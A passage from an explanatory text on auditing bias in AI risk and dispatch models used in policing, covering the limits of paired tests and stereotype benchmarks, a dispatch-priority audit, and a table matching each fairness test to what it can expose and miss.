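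Paired tests also miss bias that enters through proxies or wrong labels. A model that flags everyone from a heavily patrolled postcode will give the same answer when a researcher changes only the person's race. The researcher could change the postcode too, but then any difference in the output might partly reflect a real difference in crime.

### Why bias benchmarks may not predict disparities

Developers often measure bias in language models with standard sets of questions, such as one about which child is bad at maths. A good score is some evidence that the model avoids stereotypes in its answers, but much weaker evidence that it will treat groups fairly when it predicts rearrest or sets the priority of a call.

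A benchmark can reward the answer "unknown", but a risk tool usually has to give everyone a score. A model that has learned to say "unknown" has not necessarily learned to give similar scores to similar people. Benchmark questions also tend to name the relevant groups, whereas a crime model may distinguish them by postcode or previous arrests.

Scores that count stereotyped answers can miss other kinds of unequal treatment. In the dispatch audit, the average priority was lower when the man who followed the caller was described as Black. A model could get a good stereotype score for this, although the description still changed the police response.

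The fine-tuning experiments described earlier provide more direct evidence. Neither tests of word associations nor tests of general harmful behaviour detected the unequal treatment that researchers found when they tested the relevant task.

Guey and colleagues argue that having a model choose from fixed dispatch priorities is a better test than having people or another model rate its open-ended answers, because each priority corresponds to a different police response. This makes the results easier to interpret. But the study did not compare its results with benchmark scores or decisions at a real dispatch centre, so it doesn't show which test better predicts real disparities. An agency would also need to repeat the audit after fine-tuning a model on its own call records, which may contain its dispatchers' past biases.

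### Which test for which fault

The table also includes the tests from earlier sections. A model can pass one test and fail another, so developers should choose tests based on how they think the data or the model might be wrong.

| Test | What it needs | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out records | Records set aside before training | Overfitting | Errors shared by all the records |
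| Injected errors | Labels the researcher trusts | How wrong or missing data affect a model or constraint | Whether the real records have the same faults |
| Search for suspicious labels | Predictions for records outside the model's training data | Label errors that differ between groups | Consistent errors that the model has learned |
| Sensitivity analysis | A plausible range of error | Fairness findings that wrong labels or missing people could overturn | The actual amount of error |
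| Paired inputs | Cases in which only the group changes | Direct use of group membership | Proxies and wrong labels |
| Stereotype benchmark | Questions with agreed answers | Stereotypes in a model's language | Disparities in a specific prediction task |
| Reweighting | Data on the target population | Unfairness hidden by censored data | Selection based on unrecorded information |
| Time split | Records from a later period | Failure under distribution shift | Errors present in both periods |
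| Comparison before and after fine-tuning | Both versions of the model and the same test | Loss of earlier debiasing | Bias that both versions share |
| Probe | The model's activations and people's group membership | Group information kept inside the model | Whether the model uses that information |
| Simulated retraining | Assumptions about crime and how police detect it | Feedback loops | Effects outside those assumptions |
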